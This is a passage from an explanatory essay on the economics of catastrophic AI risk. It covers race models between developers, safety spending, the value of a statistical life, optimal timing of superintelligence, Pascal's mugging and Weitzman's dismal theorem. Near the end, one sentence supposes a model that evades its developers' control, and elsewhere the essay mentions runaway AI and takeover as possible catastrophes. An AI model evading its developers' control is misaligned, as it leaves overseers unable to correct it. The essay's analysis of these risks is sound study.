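| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A leading team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. News that a rival has stopped may calm the race, but news that it has nearly caught up may intensify it. Reducing enmity between teams is safer than sharing such news. In a model with five teams that know nothing about each other's progress, lowering the enmity parameter e to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent.

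### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers the end of a race, when either of two players could release an AGI. Releasing it costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and brings the leader V, and otherwise both players lose D. If the follower gets no share of the prize, their expected payoffs are

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

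The loss from a disaster, D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. A player will therefore release the AGI as soon as V is greater than I/π, however large D is. But the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If I is 10, π is 80 percent and D is 300, the region runs from 12.5 to 87.5. If D doubles, the upper end rises to 162.5 but the lower end stays at 12.5, so neither player becomes more careful.

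This cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, the other will release an equally dangerous AGI. Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both wait. An earlier RAND model does include it. As Tan summarises that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, while his own describes a race already under way.

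Fear of disaster can even speed up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 75 percent. If a disaster means a loss of 300, leading reduces the expected loss by 5 percent of 300, or 15. That is more than the AGI costs to release, so the player would release it even if it had no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei and Elon Musk. Two rivals will both hurry if each believes it is the safer one, even though at least one of them is wrong.

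Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race by itself, because a higher D changes nothing. That seems too pessimistic even under his own formula. If a disaster convinced the players that π was 40 percent instead of 80, the value needed to trigger a release would double, from 12.5 to 25.

### When the assumptions fail

These models generally assume that the winner takes most of the prize, that safety work slows firms down, and that a catastrophe would harm everyone. Suppose the two firms in the original example agreed to split the prize equally, whoever won it. A firm would then lose 20 if only one of them built, whether it was the builder or not. If both built, each would lose 37.5. Each firm would therefore do best to stay out, whatever the other did. For this reason, Tan recommends treaties that share the winner's profits.

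Publishing research could have a similar effect. In Gan's model, if every laboratory shared its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and all of them would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, and foreign rivals read what they publish. So far no AI company seems to have held a lasting monopoly, which suggests the prize is less concentrated than these models assume. But companies race for the prize they expect, which may be much bigger.

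Safety can also help a company compete. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model and several that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but the supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) likewise predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable spending to prevent many kinds of accident, partly because safety is hard to separate from quality. This incentive applies mainly to failures that customers can see.

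Competition can even delay a release. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experience. However, the firm can learn from a rival's mistake only if the firm survives that mistake.

If a catastrophe did not harm everyone, a company would get some protection from waiting. With the numbers above, the value needed to trigger a release would rise from 12.5 to 87.5. Tan compares this to nuclear deterrence, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so the damage a war would do discourages it from attacking.

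Economists also disagree about whether more competitors always increase the danger. Polborn co-wrote the paper on the AGI race, but in his earlier model, adding firms can lower the risk. The least careful firm in that model determines the risk for everyone, and looser restrictions make a firm's technology stronger. More firms can help because a little extra recklessness has a good chance of deciding the winner between two firms, but probably not among ten. In one example, the gain from winning is only a tenth as large as the loss from catastrophe, but small differences in strength nearly decide the contest. Even in the most careful equilibrium, the probability of catastrophe is about 42 percent with two firms, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

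In Polborn's model a single developer would be safer than any of these, but still dangerous. The lone firm in the original example expects to gain 20, so it builds and exposes everyone else to a 20 percent chance of doom. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a monopolist advances the technology somewhat before it stops. A company without rivals might also turn its economic power into political control. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a warning that this could lead to "a world government dictatorship". Merging the laboratories could therefore reduce the existential risk from competition but increase the existential risk from dictatorship.

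### Do companies behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people into a simple race in which unsafe development was faster. They often chose it, even in the version with the highest risk to themselves. Players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. Players were more likely to switch to safe development if a competitor had just chosen it, which fits the idea that restraint can spread. But this was a game, in which unsafe choices didn't endanger anyone else's life.

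Some companies' safety policies make exceptions based on what their rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to a danger that already existed. The firm in the example reasons the same way when it joins a race because doom is already possible. If every company had such a clause, one careless developer could allow all the others to loosen their requirements.

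Companies also appear to have cut corners on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future superintelligent AI, after both its leaders resigned. Tan treats this as evidence of racing, though a company can close a team for other reasons. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors. They also find little evidence about how well leading companies' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

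Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause the release of new advanced models does not fit the simple story that no company dares to slow down first. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect rivals to slow down too if those rivals thought the commitment was firm, while Gan would expect them to slow down only part of the way. Because the pause is voluntary, rivals have reason to doubt that it will last.

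## How much would it be worth giving up to reduce the risk?

Delaying an AI model, testing it for longer and hiring people to study its dangers all cost money. Anthropic gave up sales when it paused new releases in November 2026. If advanced AI would cure diseases, a long pause by every company would also mean that people die who could have been saved. To weigh these losses against a chance of extinction, economists start from how much people are willing to pay for their own safety.

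### The value of a statistical life

People put a price on small risks when they pay more for a safer car or take a dangerous job for higher wages. Suppose 100,000 workers each accept an extra $100 a year for a job that adds 1 in 100,000 to their yearly risk of death. Together they receive $10 million a year, and on average one more of them dies each year. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, expressed per life saved. American government agencies use roughly this figure to decide which safety rules are worth their cost, even though nobody would agree to die for $10 million and few people could pay that much to stay alive.

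*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same figure of $10 million per life to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US output per head (about $85,000). If the danger lies ten to twenty years ahead, people could spread the payment by giving up 5 to 10 percent of their income each year. That is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, so a measure that removes only part of it is worth less.

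Jones compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response, mostly by limiting their activities. This shows that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a risk well below 1 percent. But Jones acknowledges that nobody chose 4 percent as the right amount. People could also see Covid killing their neighbours, whereas the 1 percent risk from AI is an assumption.

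### How well would the money work?

In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part, cutting the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. Jones calculates that the best policy would be to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent.

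Because these inputs are all uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values, including starting risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

These results look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending a year's output would cost each American $85,000. In the main example, that cuts the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 at $10 million per life. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the main example seems to justify no spending. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if they cost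 the same as one.

This doesn't show that safety spending is a waste, because the assumption about how well it works is a guess. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Jones's example, the first $290 billion, or 1 percent of US output, lowers the risk by only about 0.0035 percentage points. Safety research has had little money, so cheap, useful work may remain, and the first few billion dollars could achieve far more than that.

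A more robust way to use the value of a statistical life is to calculate how much good the money must do to break even. The table includes only American lives, valued at $10 million each.

| Spending in one year | Cost per American | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $29 billion (0.1% of output) | $85 | 1 in 118,000 |
| $290 billion (1%) | $850 | 1 in 11,800 |
| $2.3 trillion (8.1%) | $6,900 | 1 in 1,450 |

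Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million can reject all three budgets without knowing how much of it the money would remove. But someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should accept the first budget if it would remove more than about a thousandth of that risk.

### Growth against extinction

Besides spending money on safety, people could give up the wealth that a dangerous AI might bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of extinction that wealth would justify. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, the γ in the formula for interest rates.

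In a simplified model, consumption per person is 1 today and will stay there without AI, while AI will either raise it tenfold at once or kill everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption, so let a year at today's consumption have a utility of 6 and death a utility of 0.

If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic and a year with consumption c is worth 6 + ln c. A tenfold rise takes utility from 6 to about 8.3. People should accept a probability of extinction p if

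(1 − p)(6 + ln 10) > 6, so p < ln 10 / (6 + ln 10), or about 28 percent.

If γ is 2, a year is worth 7 − 1/c, which is again 6 today. The same tenfold rise takes utility only to 6.9, so the highest acceptable risk is 0.9/6.9, or about 13 percent. More wealth hardly changes this, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more but still lose everything if they die. However large c becomes, 7 − 1/c stays below 7, so the acceptable risk stays below 1/7, or about 14 percent.

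Rich and poor people should therefore disagree about the gamble. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the average would accept up to a 26 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 6.5 percent. Extinction would kill both, so no single decision could suit them.

Jones's full model is less favourable to AI because consumption also grows by 2 percent a year without it. If AI raised growth to 10 percent and γ were 2, the acceptable one-off risk would be 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of pausing AI to work on safety, which is another reason not to accept a high risk immediately.

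Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the conclusion. In another version of the model, society can run the AI for as long as it likes, and each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent risk of extinction. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of 33 percent, but if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, it should never start.

### If AI also makes people live longer

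Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Suppose that in the simplified example with γ at 2, AI would also double everyone's remaining years. Someone who values all those years equally would compare 6 with 2 × 6.9, and should accept a risk of up to 57 percent. Jones gives less weight to later years, but the acceptable risk in the full model still rises from 4.9 to 29 percent if AI halves the yearly death rate.

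The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mainly on medical advances that lengthen lives. It also requires that people have no safer way to get those advances. If narrower AI systems could find most of the cures without any danger of taking over, longer lives would not be a reason to build the dangerous systems.

### A much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method but reach a far more cautious answer. They assume that AI would raise growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, set γ at 1.5 and discount the future at 3 percent a year. On those assumptions, society should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent if γ is 1 and about 0.001 percent if γ is 2.

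Most of the gap between this and Jones's answer comes from the value of life. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, utility is zero when people consume just enough to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that amount. With γ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6, based on what people pay for safety. Using 6 in Growiec and Prettner's calculation raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. The 0.28 percent is therefore weak evidence that society should refuse a risk of, say, 1 percent.

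Their other main result is more robust. They ask what people would pay to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction if nobody could stop AI. With γ at 1, people would pay 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever. In an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, that would leave them only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, so it is less extreme than it sounds. With Jones's value of life, they would still pay about 80 percent. If AI brought no such growth, people would have much less to give up.

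### Could faster growth be safer?

Giving up AI also carries risk, because nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist, and a world that stopped developing would have to live with them indefinitely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows how faster growth can lower the total risk.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year, until better defences make it safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is about 5 percent.

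Wealth can also help reduce the risk. When γ is above 1, people value life more relative to consumption as they grow richer, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The risk can then rise at first and later fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the safer period forward. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises this by about 0.7 percentage points.

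This works for dangers that last as long as a technology is in use, but other dangers come from inventing it. If the first superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone no matter when people build it, building it ten years sooner avoids none of that risk, and rushing could increase it. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, in which they accept that faster growth raises the total risk from invention if experimenting faster is disproportionately dangerous. Even so, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

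According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that an early version of the argument assumed that consumption drives the risk, whereas the worst dangers probably come from technology itself. The 2024 model lets technology raise the hazard directly, but it still relies on someone choosing sensible safety policies for the whole of society, which companies in a race may not do. The result also applies only when all technologies speed up together, not when AI advances faster than the work on controlling it. It is therefore a good argument against stopping technological progress for ever, but a weak one against slowing AI for a few years.

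### The deaths that delay would cause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread fear of AI, now argues that waiting too long to build superintelligence would also be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building one to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

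In Bostrom's simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence. If it cured ageing, their yearly risk of death would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure is the highest risk at which the gamble still adds years of life on average, and Bostrom does not recommend taking a risk that high. People would be trading a fairly secure 40 years for a 3 percent chance of 1,400, and most would surely refuse. The figure also depends on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years of life, the figure would be 33 percent.

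Waiting to launch superintelligence may be better than launching it immediately or never. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8 percent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, the delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and each year of safety work removes a tenth of what remains. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by 2 points, but the tenth cuts it by slightly less than 0.8, so the best time to launch for existing people is after about nine years.

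In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best delay is also usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. The best delay is shorter if safety work is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. Bostrom suggests moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before using it fully. This plan depends on the finished system being safe during the pause, and Anthropic has warned that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

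The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who expects to face this risk himself, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*. A commenter on LessWrong, discussing Bostrom's paper, feared that people would quote the calculation as general support for going faster. Bostrom replied that he had considered only the interests of people alive today and would not endorse that perspective as a complete view.

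### Do future people count?

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, and giving them weight usually strengthens the case for caution. In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and infinite consumption if AI goes well, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Future people would live longer too, and more of them would be alive at any time, so the gain from success is much larger. Caring about the future therefore favours caution only if AI would not greatly lengthen lives, or if people could wait and get the longer lives at less risk.

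Governments may not need to decide how much future generations count. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which can leave future generations out, already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They also argue that counting future generations fully would require extreme sacrifices from people today, which voters in a democracy would not accept.

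That analysis still applies a price based on small risks to much larger ones. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,400 trillion, or more than 100 years of US output, which nobody could pay. The method is more reliable for a policy that cuts each person's risk by 1 in 100,000, because people make choices about risks of that size. Even then, the $10 million figure comes from risks that one person faces while everyone else survives. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, because no children, friends or institutions would remain afterward. For small cuts in the risk, $10 million per life is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

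### What the world spends now

Recent totals for spending on AI safety are hard to find. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. They call the underinvestment "colossal". Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, claims that spending is more than three orders of magnitude (OOMs), or a thousand times, too low. That claim takes Jones's recommended share of output at face value, so it has the same problem with units.

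The old estimates are also far out of date. In November 2026, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, equal to a quarter of the worldwide total for 2022. Explicit budgets leave out costs such as the sales a company loses when it delays a model.

Suppose spending is now 100 times the 2020 figure, or $5 billion a year. If the United States alone paid to double it, the cost would be about $15 per American, and the extra money would break even if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 680,000. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament, who was far less worried than the experts, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. For someone who accepts that estimate, the extra $5 billion would break even if it removed one part in 2,600 of that risk. The money could fail to achieve this if there were too few good researchers to hire, or if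 the research mainly helped companies build more powerful models sooner.

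## Can a small chance of an enormous loss settle the matter?

The break-even figures for safety spending count only people alive today. If we count everyone who might ever live, the stakes are so large that almost any chance of saving humanity seems worth almost any price. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad quotes the best-known version of this calculation, in which Bostrom puts the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth at least 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

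This argument hardly depends on the catastrophe being likely. Even if the chance of success is a thousand times smaller, the expected gain is still 100,000 lives. Bostrom's figure also leaves out space colonies and minds that run as software, and including them would raise it. Thorstad thinks such estimates are inflated.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics object that this kind of reasoning would justify anything. Yudkowsky (2007) named the problem *Pascal's Mugging*, after the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite.

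*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the man has these powers and will keep his promises at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal's expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so he hands over the wallet.

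Pascal could protect himself by believing larger promises less, but not if he doubts them only in proportion to their complexity, because a promise can grow much faster than the number of words it takes to make it. Yudkowsky uses a notation in which 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, while 3^^^3, with one more arrow, is a tower of powers with 7.6 trillion threes in it. If Pascal considered only complexity, he would find a promise of 3^^^3 barely less credible than a promise of 3^^3.

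Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023) proposes a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that a different god might punish those who accept it. Some other being might reward Pascal just as richly for keeping his wallet, and without evidence either way the two possibilities roughly cancel out. With AI, there may be evidence that favours one possibility over the other, such as a trial showing that a safety test catches dangerous models.

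In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future rather than to magic. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake and buying the pint has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of saving them, buying it saves ten lives in expectation.

### Fat tails

Unlikely disasters can also dominate a calculation for less fanciful reasons. Suppose a country has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a disaster that costs $1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of one that costs $10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of one that costs $100 billion, and so on. Each step adds the same amount to the expected yearly loss:

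$100 million + $100 million + $100 million + …

The sum has no limit. Planners who ignored everything rarer than 1 in 1,000 would count $300 million and miss nearly all the danger. But if each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times less likely, the sum would be $100 million + $10 million + $1 million + …, or about $111 million, and the planners could safely ignore the rarest disasters. The first country's losses have a fat tail, which means extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

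### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman feared that climate change was like the first series. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called a "dismal theorem" from two main premises.

One premise is that people are deeply uncertain about how widely outcomes can vary. Suppose future consumption depends on a quantity that follows a bell curve with a known average. If people also know the spread of the curve, the chance of an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate the spread from ten past observations, the chance is about 1 in 3,700. More observations reduce this chance, but for sufficiently extreme outcomes it stays much higher than it would if the spread were known, because a limited record contains few extreme events or none.

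The other premise is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption nears zero. If risk aversion (γ) is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level as it is to people today, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to a hundredth.

Together, these premises mean that as disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of an extra dollar rises. People should then give up an unlimited amount today to guarantee one more unit of future consumption.

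Weitzman did not think that anyone would pay an infinite price. He therefore set a floor under consumption, based on what people would pay to survive, which puts a ceiling on the loss. If survival is worth λ times current consumption and γ is 2, the largest share of consumption that people should give up to remove a probability q of catastrophe is

qλ / (1 + qλ).

| Value of survival (λ) | 5% risk | 0.5% risk | One-in-a-billion risk |
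|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 33% | 0.00001% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 83% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.998% | 99.98% | 0.1% |

Weitzman took 100 as a rough figure for one person's life and assumed that the figure for civilisation, which he had no way to measure, was much higher.

### Nordhaus's reply

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replies that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) challenges the premise that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If the world could deflect an asteroid for $10 trillion, that premise implies it should pay however unlikely the impact is, even if the probability is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and would treat zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

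He also shows that a fat tail alone does not produce an infinite result. In a simplified version of the model, the result is infinite only if γ is at least 1 + k, where k measures how quickly disasters become rarer as they get worse. Nordhaus estimated k at about 2.3 to 4.5, using large falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. If k is 3, γ must be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. This is weak evidence about global catastrophes, however, because every country in the data could still trade with the rest of the world, and none died out.

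Another objection is that the theorem leaves out policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect anyone's choice, however terrible they are.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) had already accepted that a ceiling removes the infinity, but answered that the result then depends heavily on where the ceiling is, and that nobody knows where to put it. The table supports him for a 0.5 percent risk, where raising λ from 100 to 1,000 raises the acceptable sacrifice from a third of consumption to five-sixths. But a one-in-a-billion risk justifies almost no sacrifice at either value, which supports Nordhaus.

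### Does the theorem carry over to AI?

Both economists mention something like AI in passing. Weitzman's list of possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems", and Nordhaus's includes "robotic enslavement". Weitzman thought climate change was the most worrying item on his list, but admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition".

Weitzman wanted people to assess each danger by how much they already knew about it. For example, astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Genes that escape from modified crops have to compete with wild plants that have survived millions of years of natural selection. Nobody has comparable knowledge to limit estimates of the danger from AI, so his reasoning might seem to apply fully.

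But the theorem applies poorly to AI, because it needs a known mechanism of uncertain strength. Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet but disagree about how much. Weitzman could therefore combine 22 studies of the same quantity, which gave roughly a 5 percent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7°C. People disagree about whether a mechanism for losing control to AI even exists, and there is no set of measurements from which to estimate the spread of possible outcomes.

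Extinction is also a single outcome, not a series of ever larger losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the mechanism exists and will kill everyone. If the loss has a ceiling, the expected loss is 5 percent of that ceiling, and the shape of the tail makes no difference. Without a ceiling, the expected loss is infinite whether the chance is 5 percent or one in a billion, which is Pascal's mugging again. Fat tails are more useful for thinking about AI accidents and cyberattacks, which can cause losses of many sizes.

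One part of Weitzman's argument does apply to AI. He criticised analysts who treat a small, imprecise probability as zero. If someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, their overall probability is still about 5 percent.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even if each catastrophe is worth preventing, it may be a mistake to prevent them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, imagine two disasters that will each halve future consumption. Society can prevent either one by giving up 35 percent of its consumption, both now and later. With γ at 2, preventing either disaster alone is worth a sacrifice of up to 40 percent, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves both projects. The results are as follows:

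| Disasters prevented | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 25 | −5.00 |
| One | 65 | 32.5 | −4.62 |
| Both | 42 | 42 | −4.73 |

Society does best by preventing only one of the two disasters, because paying to prevent the first makes people poorer and paying to prevent the second would then hurt more. Martin and Pindyck also give a case with three disasters in which society should prevent the two lesser disasters and not the worst one.

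The method can change the priority of every danger on a list. Martin and Pindyck applied it to seven dangers, including viruses, nuclear terrorism and floods, but not AI. Their chart, reproduced in Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?*, shows that the best set of dangers to prevent depends on risk aversion and patience.

Small projects don't interfere with each other in this way unless there are very many of them. Spending a few billion dollars on AI safety would hardly affect what the world can spend on vaccines, but spending Jones's average of 8.1 percent of output a year would noticeably reduce it.

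Extinction also differs from the disasters in the example because the risk of it lowers the value of preventing other losses. A flood barrier, for instance, has no benefit if humanity dies out before the flood. A disaster that makes people poorer raises that value, because further losses hurt people more when they have less.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics of AI companies often make a similar point about attention. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid dealing with known harms. She notes that the executives' warnings in September came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

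Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly attracts investment, lets executives dominate the debate, and turns public discussion and new laws towards future systems. In this argument, these effects then distract people from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this and may also explain the growing fear of AI. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. Many academics and campaigners with no stake in the companies also signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which counts against the claim that executives dominate the debate.

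The complaint is more convincing about legislators' time than about money. If a parliament can pass only one AI law a year, a law on superintelligence may delay one on biased hiring software. But a single law can sometimes serve both purposes. Martin and Pindyck allow for such overlap in their model, noting that work to prevent nuclear terrorism might also help prevent bioterrorism. Similarly, a duty to report serious incidents could reveal both a chatbot that harms children and a model that evades its developers' control.

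Even if the distraction is real, how much diverted effort is acceptable depends on how likely the catastrophe is.

### Planning for the worst case

Some people would avoid probabilities altogether by using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone who always followed it would never get into a car for pleasure, since the worst outcome of a drive is death.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who oversaw federal regulation under President Obama, argued in a 2020 article that regulators should generally not use maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He called it a terrible rule in most cases, but thought it could make sense if the worst case was catastrophic and nobody could assign probabilities to the outcomes. Even then, he warned, the case for it weakens if avoiding the danger is very expensive or means giving up very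 large gains.

Cheap precautions against AI, such as protecting a model from theft, pass this test easily. A permanent ban might not, because AI could also bring what Sunstein calls "miracles", such as cures for major diseases. Maximin may not even support a ban. If humanity could also die in a plague that only advanced AI would have stopped, banning AI and allowing it have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

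### Five percent or one in a billion?

Whether Pascal's mugging is a good objection depends on how small the probability is. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests that it does not apply to risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against them. Pilots, for example, train for engine failures even though they cause a fatal crash in fewer than one in a million airline flights. A commenter on the piece argues that an even smaller probability can deserve attention if it rests on good evidence, such as a well-tested model of asteroid impacts.

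People who work on AI safety rarely rely on tiny probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that some of them, when asked how likely humanity was to die out in the next decade, gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 percent. Their answers may be too high, but even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent by 2100 is almost four million times one in a billion.

But a high risk of catastrophe does not by itself answer the objection, because what matters is how much an action changes the probability. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* describes a case in which God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to guarantee heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

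Suppose a safety programme would remove a thousandth of the risk of extinction. If the risk is 5 percent, the programme has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving eight billion people, so it saves 400,000 lives on average. If the risk is one in a billion, it saves 0.008 lives on average. To justify a large budget in the second case, supporters would have to count vast numbers of future people or set an enormous upper limit on the value of survival, which is the same reasoning as in Pascal's mugging.

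The 5 percent claim doesn't depend on future people, infinite losses or a fat tail, so objections to those don't refute it. A critic can still argue that the 5 percent figure lacks good evidence, that the programme wouldn't work or might make things worse, or that the money would do more good elsewhere. If doubts about the evidence justify cutting the estimate a hundredfold, to 0.05 percent, the same programme would still save 4,000 lives on average, and whether that is worth the price is an ordinary cost-benefit question.

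## Should governments regulate before the danger is shown?

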